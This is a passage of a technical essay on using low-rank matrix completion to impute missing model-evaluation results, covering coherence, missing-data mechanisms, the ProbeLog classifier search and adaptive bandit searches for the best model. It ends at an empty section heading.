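A rank-1 table fits these responses exactly if models A to D have the numbers 2, 3, 1 and 2 and inputs 1 to 4 have the numbers 1, 2, 1 and 3. Model A's response to input 3 is then 2, and model C's response to input 1 is 1. But if we multiply the numbers of C and D by ten and divide those of inputs 3 and 4 by ten, the fit to the measured responses is still exact, while A's response to input 3 becomes 0.2 and C's response to input 1 becomes 10. We therefore can't tell from the table whether C and D are strong models that ran on hard inputs or weak models that ran on easy ones.

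The table has eight measurements and only seven free numbers, so comparing the counts does not reveal that the missing values are undetermined. Factorisation software with a penalty doesn't reveal it either, because it returns the solution with the smallest penalty even when other solutions fit the measurements equally well. Here, one response connecting the two blocks would be enough. If model A scored 4 on input 3, that input's number would have to be 2, and every other missing value could then be calculated. At rank *r*, connecting two separate blocks takes at least *r*² such measurements, or 2,500 at rank 50.

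*Partial Matrix Completion* (Hazan, Kalai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem using viewers in two countries who rate only films from their own country. Among models, the problem could arise if one laboratory ran only its own models on its own tests. It is very unlikely when each model is run on an independent random subset of the inputs, because nearly every pair of models then shares a few inputs.

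*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise condition for predicting a single missing response. To predict model *i* on input *j*, the method requires other models that ran on input *j*, and a set of inputs on which model *i* and all of those models ran. Model *i*'s vector must also be a weighted sum of the other models' vectors. The weights can then be estimated from the shared inputs and applied to the other models' responses to input *j*. Nobody can check the weighted-sum requirement directly because the vectors are unknown, but a poor fit on the shared inputs suggests that it fails.

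Complete blocks of this kind hardly exist when each model is run on its own random 4% of the 8,000 inputs. On average, two models share 13 inputs and three share about 0.5. Factorisation has to use chains of partial overlap instead, in which model A shares some inputs with B and B shares others with C. Anchor models make the local condition much easier to meet. If the anchors have been run on every input, each one shares all 320 of the target's inputs, and the main uncertainty is whether the target resembles a mixture of the anchors.

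### Patterns spread over many entries

Candès and Recht give a simple example of a low-rank table that random measurements can fail to recover. One entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The table has rank 1, so it has few free numbers, but a sample that misses the 1 contains only zeros. Even when 90% of the entries are measured, there is a 10% chance of this happening.

Theorems exclude such tables by limiting their coherence, which measures how far the patterns concentrate on a few rows or columns. To compute it for the columns, we write the *r* patterns so that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. If $q_{jk}$ is the value of pattern *k* on input *j*, the coherence is

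$$\mu=\frac{N}{r}\,\max_j\sum_{k=1}^{r}q_{jk}^2 .$$

The sum measures how strongly input *j* appears in the patterns. Its average over all inputs is *r*/*N*, so the coherence is the largest sum divided by the average. It ranges from 1, when the patterns are spread evenly, to *N*/*r*, when some pattern lies entirely on one input. The same formula applies to the rows. A table with low coherence on both sides is called incoherent.

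With 8,000 inputs and a single pattern spread evenly over all of them, the coherence is 1. If the pattern covers only ten inputs, the coherence is 800. With 50 patterns, one covering ten inputs and the others spread evenly over all of them, it is about 17.

Recht used this measure to prove a recovery theorem with explicit constants. For a table with *M* rows and *N* columns, where *M* is the larger, nuclear-norm minimisation recovers every entry with high probability if the number of randomly chosen measurements is at least

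$$32\,\beta\,K\,r\,(M+N)\,\bigl[\log(2M)\bigr]^2 .$$

Here *K* is the larger of $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1^2$, where $\mu_0$ is the limit on the coherence of the rows and columns, and $\mu_1$ is a related limit on how far the patterns of both sides concentrate on the same entry. The number β is greater than 1, and raising it makes failure less likely. A pattern confined to ten inputs, as in the example with 50 patterns, therefore multiplies the required number of measurements by at least 17.

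The theorem can't be used to justify a sampling design for the table of image classifiers. At rank 50, with both limits at their minimum of 1 and β barely above 1, it requires 21.6 billion measurements, about 32 times as many as the table has entries. Even at rank 1, it requires 63% of the table. The formula is more useful for showing how the required fraction falls as a table grows. For a square table of rank 10, the fraction is 13.5% with a million rows and columns, and 1.8% with ten million.

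There is also a limit below which every method fails. *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion* (2013) restates a result by Candès and Tao for square tables in which each entry has the same chance *p* of being measured. Suppose that

$$p<\frac{\mu_0\,r\,\log(2n)}{2n}.$$

If too few entries are measured, then with a probability of at least one in four, infinitely many different tables with the same rank and coherence limit fit the measurements. For a table with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, a rank of 50 and a coherence of 1, the minimum is 3.0% of the entries, whereas counting free numbers gives 1.2%. Theory gives little guidance between the 3% at which recovery might become possible and the far larger number that Recht's theorem requires, so an evaluator has to hide some known entries and check how well the method predicts them.

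The theorems also assume that each measured entry is drawn separately, but one run of an image classifier fills about 57 rows of the same column. Those 57 entries are likely to contain overlapping information, so the figure of six measurements per free number overstates how much the evaluator has learned.

### Gaps unrelated to the responses

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which data can be missing. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, defines them by how the probability of the mask depends on the complete table:

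- Responses are missing completely at random if the mask does not depend on any responses, measured or unmeasured. Drawing each model's inputs by lot achieves this.
- They are missing at random if the mask depends only on responses that we have measured. This happens when an evaluator drops a model because of its score on the first 50 questions, which are on record.
- They are missing not at random if the mask depends on the missing values themselves, even after we take the measured ones into account. This happens when a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the announcement.

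The term "missing at random" is confusing because the gaps in such data can follow a strict rule. These gaps can still bias a plain average. For example, a model dropped from the search after 50 questions is more likely to have been unlucky on them, so its sample mean tends to be too low.

Fan considers missingness completely at random a strong assumption that real data rarely satisfy. An evaluator can satisfy it by drawing the inputs at random and recording every result. If the evaluator instead counts runs that exceed a time limit as missing, and models tend to exceed it on questions they would get wrong, then responses are missing not at random even though the inputs were drawn at random.

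Selective reporting biases imputed scores because the published scores tend to be high in ways that other models' scores can't predict. Suppose a model scores 65 on five benchmarks and 55 on five others, and the other models' results give no reason to expect the difference. If its developer publishes only the five higher scores, the model looks like one that scores 65 everywhere, so imputation fills the gaps with values around 65, ten points too high. Adding more models to the table doesn't correct this bias. Hiding some of the published scores to test the imputation doesn't reveal it either, because those scores went through the same selection.

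Agarwal and colleagues compared masks in a noiseless simulation. When each entry had the same 35% chance of being present, their own method and a version of Soft-Impute both did well. When an entry's chance depended on its value, Soft-Impute's error was considerably larger, despite a standard correction for unequal chances, while their method remained accurate. Their method also had the lowest average error under a harder mask, in which some entries had no chance of being measured, but its accuracy there varied more from trial to trial.

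The usual correction weights each measured entry by one divided by its probability of being measured, so an entry with a 1% chance counts a hundred times. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, object that these weights vary widely when few entries are measured and depend heavily on a correct model of the mask. They instead fit one low-rank model to the values and another to the log-odds that an entry is measured, and link the two models' vectors. In their tests on simulated and real data, this method predicted missing entries better than competing methods. It helps only if the mask carries information about the values, as when people rate the films they expected to like. If the evaluator has deliberately given some models more inputs than others, the probabilities are already known and don't need to be estimated.

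Public score tables violate the assumption that gaps are spread uniformly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their table has too many scores for popular models on popular benchmarks. They therefore support their results with tests on hidden scores rather than with recovery theorems.

### The rank of real response matrices

The low-rank assumption is the easiest to check, because some tables are complete or have complete parts. Three studies have compared ranks on model evaluations, and their results differ greatly.

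| | Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Fisch and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | Score on a whole benchmark | Score on one prompt | Score on one question |
| Rows | 84 | 12 to 825 | 103 to 205 |
| Data available | 23.3% of the table | Half of each target row, plus anchor models | Small budgets, starting at 5% of the table |
| Measure of success | Error on hidden scores | Width of the confidence interval | Finding the best row |
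| Best rank | 2 | 32, the highest tried | 1, out of 1, 2 and 5 |

In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) used tables in which each row is a language model, a setting of a model, or a prompt given to a single model. The different measures of success explain some of the disagreement about rank. Most of the rest is probably due to noise in single responses and the amount of data.

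The evidence for rank 2 comes from averages over whole benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined blocks of their table that had no missing scores, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. In each block, the strongest pattern explained between 78% and 90% of the variation, and the two strongest together explained between 91% and 98%. But small blocks can contain only a few patterns. After subtracting the column averages, a block with six models has at most five, so the two strongest must explain at least 40% of the variation whatever the data. Rank 2 also gave the lowest error on hidden scores, which is stronger evidence than these percentages.

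The patterns also make sense. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed the table at rank 2, all 133 benchmarks had the same sign in the first pattern, which ranks models by general capability. The second pattern separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Earlier studies that they cite found similarly few patterns. One found three across 27 tasks and 29 models, and another found that a single pattern explained 85% of the variation across 12 benchmarks and 591 models.

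Tables of results on single prompts fit a low-rank structure less closely. Fisch and colleagues describe their tables, where up to 16 patterns cover just over half of the variation, as having a low effective rank. That description is fair for tables with hundreds of rows, but the patterns still miss nearly half of the variation.

Zhou and colleagues compare the strengths of the patterns in each of their six tables. In a table of 205 prompts and 784 school mathematics problems, the second pattern had 16.5% of the strength of the first, the third 15.9% and the fourth 15.4%. They take the large drop after the first pattern as support for rank 1, but a drop like this doesn't show that the responses are predictable. In a table of the same size filled with coin flips, scored 0 or 1, the second pattern would have about 11% of the strength of the first, and the next few would be nearly as strong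 as the second. The first pattern is strong because the entries have a positive average. The slow decline after it, in both the real table and the coin flips, is what we would expect from many small, unrelated deviations.

Right-or-wrong marks contain such deviations even if the underlying probabilities follow a simple pattern. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. The best possible prediction is 0.7, which will be off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. The expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no method can get below this noise floor, however many other models it learns from. If every model had a 70% chance on every question, the table of probabilities would have rank 1, but the table of marks would almost certainly have the highest rank its size allows.

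The noise floor also limits how much of the variation any number of patterns can usefully explain. Suppose half of the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and the other half have a 50% chance. The variance of the marks is 0.21, and the difference between the two kinds of question accounts for 0.04 of it. Even exact knowledge of every probability would therefore explain only 19% of the variance. A factorisation that explains more than this on the entries used to fit it has fitted some of the noise.

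Some of this is not strictly random. A model that always chooses its most likely answer will generally give the same response when asked again, but its mark may still depend on a quirk of the wording that affects no other model in the same way. The distinction matters little for imputation, because a pattern that only one model follows can't be learned from the others.

A matrix of benchmark scores has a much lower rank than a matrix of individual responses because averaging over questions removes most of the noise. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score is 8.4 percentage points on a test with 30 questions and 0.5 points on one with 8,000.

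The amount of data explains why two studies of single prompts favoured opposite ends of the range of ranks. In the table with 205 prompts, 5% of the entries is about 8,000 marks. Rank 1 has 988 free numbers, or about eight marks for each, whereas rank 5 has 4,920, or about 1.6 marks for each. Zhou and colleagues also fitted their factors without a penalty, so the extra patterns could fit the noise. They attribute the advantage of rank 1 to this overfitting. Fisch and colleagues had half of each target model's responses and a set of anchor models, which was enough to estimate weaker patterns. The best rank for imputation is therefore the number of patterns that the data can support, which may be far below the rank of the table. The confidence intervals of Fisch and colleagues do not depend on the table having a low rank, but they cover only average scores, not single responses.

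### Odd behaviour on a few probes

Suppose a model behaves normally on 7,990 of 8,000 probes and oddly on the other ten, in a way that no other model shares. If it runs on a random 5% of the probes, the chance of seeing at least one odd response is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Raising that chance to 95% would require running the model on about 26% of the probes.

Imputation can't make up for the missing observations. The measured responses look like those of an ordinary model, so the method gives the model an ordinary vector and fills the gaps with ordinary values. Even if one odd response turns up among the 400 measured, it has little influence on the fit and looks much like noise. This hardly affects the average score, because ten responses out of 8,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.125 percentage points. But the completed row misleads anyone looking for models with unusual behaviour, because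 it seems to show that the model responds normally to probes it never ran on.

This is a less extreme version of the table with a single 1. The odd behaviour adds a pattern that covers ten columns but only one row, if each model has one row. In a rank-50 table with 85,000 rows, this gives the rows the highest possible coherence, 1,700. Choosing each input based on earlier results would not solve the problem either. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* points out that, even with adaptive choices, finding a single non-zero entry takes a number of measurements proportional to the size of the table.

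Imputation is more likely to work if many models share the odd behaviour, for instance because they descend from the same parent, since their measured responses can then establish a pattern. But the method still needs evidence that a new model belongs to the group, either an odd response from that model or some resemblance to the group on ordinary probes.

One option is to leave uncertain entries empty, which Hazan and colleagues call partial matrix completion. Their method first fills the whole table with a standard algorithm, then gives each entry a confidence between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the entry should be left empty. It aims to maximize the total confidence while keeping the average squared error, weighted by confidence, below a chosen limit ε. Since the true values are unknown, the method considers all tables of suitable complexity that nearly agree with the completed one on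 the measured entries. It chooses confidences that keep this error below ε whichever of these tables is the true one.

The guarantee applies to a table of rank *k* with values between −1 and 1, in which the measured entries are a uniform random sample from some part of the table. The method does not need to know which part. For a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, it needs a number of measurements of at least

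$$c_0\,\frac{k(m+n)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c_0$ is an unspecified constant. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the total confidence is then at least as large as the number of entries in that part, and the weighted average squared error is at most ε. The algorithm that achieves this is too slow for practical use. A faster one gives the same guarantee but needs more measurements by a factor of about *k*²/ε², which is 400 for a rank of 2 and an ε of 0.1.

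Partial completion suits tables with separate blocks. In a simulation by Hazan and colleagues, some viewers rated only comedies and others only horror films, and the method filled in each group's ratings for its own kind of film, about half of the table. Partial completion does not prevent errors for the model with ten odd responses. When the mask is random over the whole table, every entry belongs to the sampled part, so the guarantee allows the method to fill in everything. The guarantee limits only the average error, and ten wrong entries in a large table barely change that average. The method also assigns confidence from the locations of the measured entries, not their values, so measuring an odd response would not lower its confidence in the rest of that row.

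A stricter rule would fill an entry only if every low-rank table that fits the measurements gives it nearly the same value. Hazan and colleagues explain that this rule fails because it would leave every gap empty, even when all the measured entries are 1. A table with −1 in any one gap and 1 everywhere else has rank 2 and fits those measurements as well as a table of all 1s does.

If the evaluator knows in advance which probes might reveal unusual behaviour, it is better to run every model on them, so that those columns need no imputation. For 1,500 models and ten probes, this takes 15,000 runs, compared with 600,000 for a random 5% of the table. The chance of detecting unusual behaviour on probes that nobody suspects depends only on the observed fraction.

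## An experiment on searching a model repository

Kahana and colleagues tested imputation on a real table with only 4% of its entries filled in, a setting where recovery theorems can't establish how well it works. Their February 2025 paper, *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, introduced collaborative probing to reduce the computation needed for a search method called ProbeLog. A ProbeLog user wants an image classifier that recognises a certain thing, such as dogs. A large repository probably contains several, but a text search finds only those whose documentation mentions dogs.

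On Hugging Face, that documentation consists mainly of model cards, pages on which uploaders describe their models. Kahana and colleagues examined 1.2 million cards and report that 60% of models have no information in theirs. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models have a card and that the median card is about 238 words long. Both findings can be true, since an uploader can create a card and leave it nearly empty. ProbeLog ignores the cards and compares how the classifiers respond to images.

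### From responses to a search

ProbeLog describes each logit separately. If $f(x)_i$ is the value of logit *i* when classifier *f* runs on image *x*, the logit's descriptor is

$$\bigl[\,f(x_1)_i,\;f(x_2)_i,\;\dots,\;f(x_n)_i\,\bigr],$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the probes, in the same order for every classifier. This is one row of the response matrix. Normalisation then puts all rows on a common scale, for instance by subtracting a row's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without it, a logit that ranges from −5 to 20 would look nothing like one that ranges from 0 to 1, even if both rise on the same images.

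A single descriptor for the whole classifier would take less storage, but two classifiers that both recognise dogs may have no other category in common. When Kahana and colleagues averaged each classifier's logits into one descriptor, the search did much worse, and in two of their five tests its first result was never correct.

To search by text for "dog", ProbeLog builds a descriptor of the word using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors that are similar when an image and a text match. The descriptor is a row with one number per probe, the dot product of the vector for "dog" and the probe's vector. This number is high for pictures of dogs and low for most others. CLIP has to process the probes only once, and the row has no missing entries.

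The search then looks for the logits closest to this row, but it compares only the *k* probes on which the query has its highest values:

$$D(q,d)^2=\sum_{j\,\in\,T_k(q)}(q_j-d_j)^2 .$$

Here *q* is the query's row, *d* is the row of a logit in the repository, and $T_k(q)$ is the set of the query's *k* strongest probes, typically a few tens out of thousands. The invented values below show why the restriction matters.

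| | Dog on a beach | Dog in a car | Cat | Pizza | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query "dog" | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| A dog logit | 1.1 | 1.0 | −1.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| A cat logit | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | −1.3 | −1.1 |

Over all five images, the squared distance from the query is 2.96 for the dog logit and 2.74 for the cat logit, so the search would return the cat logit. Over only the query's two strongest probes, the distance is 0.04 for the dog logit and 0.73 for the cat logit, so the search would return the dog logit. Kahana and colleagues suspect that logits are noisy in general, and that high values are more consistent between logits for the same concept.

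Their tests support this. In a text search of their larger collection, the first result was correct for 43.8% of concepts with the strongest probes, 16.9% with all probes, 6.3% with randomly chosen probes and 2.3% with the weakest ones. Without normalisation, the figure was 0% even with the strongest probes.

### Two collections of classifiers

The larger collection, INet-Hub, consists of the 1,500 classifiers from the earlier examples. Kahana and colleagues trained each one on its own random selection of 15 to 200 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Nine in ten started from one of 49 pretrained networks, and the rest started from scratch. On average, each category has about 85 corresponding logits across the collection.

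The smaller collection, HF-Hub, consists of 71 classifiers that users uploaded to Hugging Face, with more than 400 logits in total. Users name their categories as they like, so the team decided by hand which results to accept. They accepted a logit for Siamese cats as a result for "cat", but not one for huskies as a result for "golden retriever".

The probes were photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The main tests ran every classifier on the same 4,000 photographs, so there were no missing responses to fill in.

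| Query | Collection searched | First result correct | Correct result in top five | First result correct, all probes compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INet-Hub logit | INet-Hub | 72.8% | 92.6% | 59.9% |
| INet-Hub logit | HF-Hub | 26.1% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| HF-Hub logit | INet-Hub | 40.6% | 58.6% | 15.3% |
| Text | HF-Hub | 34.0% | 53.7% | 22.6% |
| Text | INet-Hub | 43.8% | 68.0% | 16.9% |

A random guess in the last of these searches would be correct about 0.1% of the time. Accuracy is highest when the query and the collection come from the same training procedure, and it drops sharply when one of them consists of real uploads.

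Adding probes improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Doubling their number to 8,000 raised the accuracy of the text search on INet-Hub from 43.8% to 47.8%. Changing the kind of image used as a probe had a larger effect. The same search reached 55.4% with ImageNet photographs in place of COCO scenes, presumably because the photographs show the categories on which the classifiers were trained. On HF-Hub, where that advantage mostly disappears, ImageNet photographs gave 33.1% and COCO scenes 34.0%. Abstract computer-generated patterns were almost useless on both collections, with an accuracy of 1.6% or less.

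### Running each classifier on 4% of the probes

Kahana and colleagues tested collaborative probing with the text search on INet-Hub and a full set of 8,000 COCO probes. They compared two versions with the same number of runs per classifier. In the plain version, all classifiers shared one random subset of the probes, and the search used only that subset. In the collaborative version, each classifier had its own subset, and the search covered all 8,000 columns of the completed table.

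At budgets below 15% of the probes, imputation raised accuracy by up to a factor of two. In the paper's main example, 4% of the probes with imputation matched the accuracy of 15% without it. The abstract reports a threefold saving.

The stated numbers don't quite agree. Four per cent of 8,000 is 320 probes, but Kahana and colleagues also write that collaborative probing needs around 400 probes per model, or 5%, before it is effective. Taken literally, this means the method matched the results of a much larger number of probes before it should have worked at all. The threshold is probably somewhat below 400, and "around 400" is a loose figure. The threefold reduction in probes fits either number, because 15% is 1,200 probes, which is 3 times 400 and 3.75 times 320. For a similar search, 400 is the safer number to plan for.

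Imputation could help a search that relies on so few probes. Suppose that 80 of the 8,000 images show a dog. A shared subset of 320 will contain about three of them, so the plain search has to tell dog logits from all others on three images. For a rarer concept with 20 images, the subset has a 44% chance of containing none, in which case every classifier misses the concept. In the collaborative version, about 60 classifiers run on each image, including every picture of a dog, and the completed table has a value for each classifier on all 80. However, the search then runs mostly on imputed values. If it compares 50 probes, only about two of a logit's 50 values are measured.

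The 15% baseline is probably much less accurate than the full set, since even halving the probes lowered accuracy by four points. At equal accuracy, the saving is therefore about threefold rather than 25-fold.

The saving in time is smaller still. INet-Hub takes up 400 GB, or about 270 MB per classifier. If a computer downloads 100 MB per second and processes 500 images per second, fetching a classifier takes 2.7 seconds, and running it takes 2.4 seconds on 1,200 images or 0.6 seconds on 320. The total falls from 5.1 to 3.3 seconds, a saving of 35%, although the number of runs falls by 73%.

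### What a successful search leaves open

Kahana and colleagues measured whether the search returned the right logits. They did not report how far the imputed responses were from the true ones, and retrieval accuracy is a poor measure of that error. A search succeeds if any one of the roughly 85 correct logits comes first, so the imputed values for the other 84 could be badly wrong without affecting the result. The result is good evidence that a completed row can be used to describe a model, but it gives an evaluator little basis for deciding whether to trust a particular imputed logit. The team could have compared the imputed responses with the true ones without any extra runs, because they already had INet-Hub's responses to all 8,000 probes.

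The comparison also changes both how the probes are drawn and whether imputation is used. A third version, with a different subset of probes for each classifier but no imputation, would have separated the two effects. It would probably have done badly, since each logit would be judged on a different handful of the query's strongest probes, but nobody has shown how much of the gain comes from the factorisation.

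INet-Hub is nearly ideal for this method because its patterns repeat many times. Every category appears in about 85 rows, and each pretrained network was the basis for about 28 classifiers, all fine-tuned by one team in the same way. Kahana and colleagues did not try imputation on HF-Hub, where the conditions are far worse. If each of its 71 classifiers ran on 4% of the probes, an average image would get responses from fewer than three of them, too few to learn much about the image. One could add HF-Hub's rows to INet-Hub's and use the INet-Hub classifiers as anchor models. It is not known whether their patterns carry over to real uploads, and the weaker results for searches between the two collections are a reason for doubt.

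Skipping an image also leaves a gap in every one of a classifier's rows, so there is no measured "cat" response to help fill in the same classifier's missing "dog" response to that image. All the information about that image has to come from other classifiers. If a classifier's 320 images include no dogs, the factorisation must infer how its dog logit responds to dogs from how it responds to sofas and buses. Such weak responses were very uninformative in the search tests. Errors tend to cluster by classifier, because an unlucky draw of images affects all of a classifier's logits.

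The search also depends on the values that a low-rank fit estimates worst. It compares logits on the query's strongest probes, where a correct logit should have unusually high values. A low-rank fit builds each row from a few common patterns, which tends to flatten these peaks, and a penalty would flatten them further.

In the example above, suppose the dog classifier never ran on the two dog pictures, and imputation gives its dog logit 0.5 and 0.3 there instead of 1.1 and 1.0. Its squared distance from the query rises from 0.04 to 1.13, and the cat logit, at 0.73, comes first. The ranking changes because the shrinkage is uneven. If imputation had halved both logits' values on these pictures, the distances would be about 0.81 for the dog logit and 1.53 for the cat logit, and the dog logit would still come first. Normalising each row after completion removes any shrinkage that affects the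 whole row equally, but it can't restore a peak that the patterns have missed. However, squared error penalises large misses heavily, which favours fits that reproduce the high observed values.

Text queries avoid one more source of error. CLIP supplies a complete row for a text query, so the search can select the query's strongest probes without imputation. If the user supplies a logit instead, and its classifier has run on only 4% of the probes, the search must select the strongest probes from imputed values, and some will rank high only because imputation overestimated them. The user could prevent this by running the classifier on every probe, which takes little compute for a single model.

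Kahana and colleagues regard their method as a simple first version. They suggest choosing each classifier's later probes based on its first responses, and using imputation that accounts for the distribution of logits. A smaller, curated set of probes would be an alternative to imputation for saving runs. The gain from ImageNet photographs suggests that the benefit could be substantial, at least when the evaluator knows roughly what users will search for. COCO scenes, for example, are a poor choice for medical concepts, and completing the table can't add information that the probes don't reveal. Generative models need a different descriptor because their outputs don't correspond to concepts.

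### Later work on model search

Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2026) have since published ProbeLog in a journal as *Zero-Shot Model Search via Text-to-Logit Matching*. They add a correction for hubs, which are logits that lie close to many queries and so turn up in unrelated searches. The correction adjusts each logit's distance to the target concept using related concepts. They also find that logits near the top of the results tend to belong to more accurate classifiers. The journal abstract no longer mentions collaborative probing or the threefold saving, so that figure comes from the 2025 version.

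Both additions matter when combining the new search with imputation. Imputed rows tend to resemble the common patterns more than real rows do, which could create more hubs. The link between rank and accuracy may also be fragile, since it depends on finer differences between correct logits than the search does.

Other researchers have taken up the descriptor more than the imputation. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) presents ProbeLog as an example of static probing, in which every model receives the same fixed inputs, and contrasts it with methods that learn their probes or adapt them to a model's responses. Kahana and colleagues, in their later search for overlooked language models, cite ProbeLog as a possible way to speed up discovery further, but add that such methods have so far worked only with small networks and benchmarks.

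*ModelLakeFishing* (Liu, Dong and Miller, 2026) searches more than 3 million models without running them. It computes a vector for each model in advance from the models' descriptions, family relationships and 247,803 published scores. A query names a dataset, a task and a performance measure. The system picks 1,000 candidates and returns ten of them, which takes about a thousandth of a second once the query has its own vector. For 29.7% of queries, the ten included the model with the best recorded score on a dataset whose scores the system had not seen. This figure can't be compared directly with ProbeLog's accuracy, because ProbeLog looks for any classifier that recognizes a concept, while this system looks for the best performer on a dataset. Only models with recorded scores can count as the best, so the test also shows little about how well the system finds the undocumented models that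 ProbeLog aims to find.

However, running all 3 million models on 320 probes each would take almost a billion runs, even with imputation. Running only the 1,000 shortlisted models would take 320,000, but the shortlist would again depend on the descriptions and published scores that many models lack.

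## Experiments on finding the best model with fewer runs

Finding the best model on a shortlist still requires running the models. Researchers use replay to test search methods that need fewer runs. They start with a complete response matrix, hide every entry, and reveal only those the search method selects. Each revealed entry counts as one run. When the budget runs out, the method chooses a model, and the researchers check that choice against the models' averages in the full matrix. Because the responses already exist, they can repeat the search hundreds of times with different random draws at almost no cost.

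Later experiments followed the design of a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They replayed searches for the best row in each of six tables.

| Table | Rows | Size | Hardness, *H*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K prompts | Prompts for Mistral-7B | 205 × 784 | 107,445 |
| PIQA prompts | Prompts for Tulu-7B | 177 × 1,546 | 66,284 |
| GSM8K models | Models and settings | 122 × 1,000 | 20,562 |
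| PIQA models | Models and settings | 103 × 1,000 | 10,273 |
| AlpacaEval without the judge | Models | 153 × 805 | 4,462 |
| AlpacaEval | Models | 154 × 805 | 966 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. The two tables of models and settings use eleven public models, among them GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, GPT-4 Turbo judges each reply against a baseline reply. GPT-4 Turbo is also one of the contestants and wins easily, so Zhou and colleagues made a second version without it. All these models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, but the difficulty of the search depends mostly on the gaps between rows, not on how high the scores are. The last column measures these gaps:

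$$H_1=\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1}{(s_{i^*}-s_i)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the average score of row *i* and $i^*$ is the best row. A rival ten points behind the winner adds 1/0.1² = 100, while a rival one point behind adds 10,000. The hardest table is therefore about as hard as one with eleven rivals a single point behind.

### Two adaptive searches

Splitting the budget evenly spends as much on hopeless models as on contenders. UCB-E, which Zhou and colleagues took from research on multi-armed bandits (the problem of a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts), keeps testing the models that may still be best. In each round it computes an upper confidence bound for every model,

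$$B_i=\bar{x}_i+\sqrt{a/k_i},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the model's sample mean so far, $k_i$ is the number of inputs it has run on, and *a* is a constant, 1 in the main tests. The model with the highest bound then runs on 32 more inputs, chosen at random from those it has not yet seen. At the end, the highest sample mean wins.

Suppose model A has answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B 10 of 16. A's bound is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 and B's is 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875, so B runs next, although its mean is lower. If B then gets 20 of its next 32 right, its mean stays at 0.625 but its bound falls to 0.77, so A runs next. A model 20 points worse than the best drops out after about 25 runs, and a model 5 points worse drops out after about 400. A model one point worse would take 10,000 runs, which is more than the number of columns in any of the six tables, so the search may have to fill both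 models' rows completely.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability of success for *M* models and *T* runs, $1-2TM\exp\bigl(-(T-M)/(18H_1)\bigr)$. The bound is of no use at these sizes because it is far below zero even for the easiest table with every entry measured.

Their other algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, adds low-rank factorisation:

1. Run a random 5% of the table.
2. Fit 64 rank-1 factorisations, each time leaving out a different random part of the measured entries.
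3. Use the average of the 64 predictions to fill each gap, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty of that gap.
4. For each model, average the measured and imputed responses over all inputs, and add five times the average uncertainty.
5. Run the model with the highest total on the 32 inputs where its predictions are most uncertain, and go back to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the method selects the model with the highest average of measured and imputed responses. The 64 fits give different predictions for an entry when the prediction depends heavily on which measurements went into the fit. Their predictions can also be similar but all wrong, for instance when a model's responses deviate from the others in a way that a single shared pattern can't describe. The standard deviation therefore captures only part of the possible error.

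### How much of the saving comes from imputation

Zhou and colleagues ran 50 trials of each method on each table. They counted a winner as correct if its true average was within 0.1 or 1 percentage point of the best, or if the difference was not statistically significant. Their main result is that the adaptive searches find a top model with 5 to 15% of the usual evaluations. Succeeding in every trial took from just under 5% of the evaluations on the easiest table to more than 20% on the hardest.

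They compared these searches with three passive methods, which ignore earlier results when choosing what to run. One measures random entries and averages each model's scores. Another runs all models on one random input at a time. The third measures random entries and fills in the rest by factorisation. On AlpacaEval without the judge, UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF both succeeded in every trial with 8% of the runs, while all three passive methods needed 80 to 90%. Factorisation alone saved few runs on this dataset, and nearly all of the tenfold reduction came from giving more runs to the better models. Half of UCB-E's 8% went on the first round, which gives each model 32 questions and fills 4% of the table.

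Imputation helped when the candidates performed similarly. On the two prompt tables, UCB-E-LRF reached high precision with about ten percentage points less of the table than UCB-E. On easy tables such as AlpacaEval, it needed two or three points more. Fitting took 142.6 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds of computation for UCB-E, but the extra time is negligible on a hard table. A full evaluation of the GSM8K prompts takes 78 hours on one graphics processor, so evaluating ten percentage points less of the table saves nearly eight hours.

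Even on the hard tables, much of the gain comes from using the predictions to decide what to measure next, not just from better estimates of the averages. Zhou and colleagues tried a variant that imputes responses to estimate each model's average but chooses inputs at random, and it did much worse than the full algorithm on the GSM8K prompts. Other settings mattered less. The results changed little for uncertainty weights between 0.1 and 5, but an ensemble of only four fits did worse on hard tables. Starting with a random 0.5% of the table worked at first but fell behind later, and starting with 10% delayed the adaptive phase too long.

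### Why adaptive choice biases the averages

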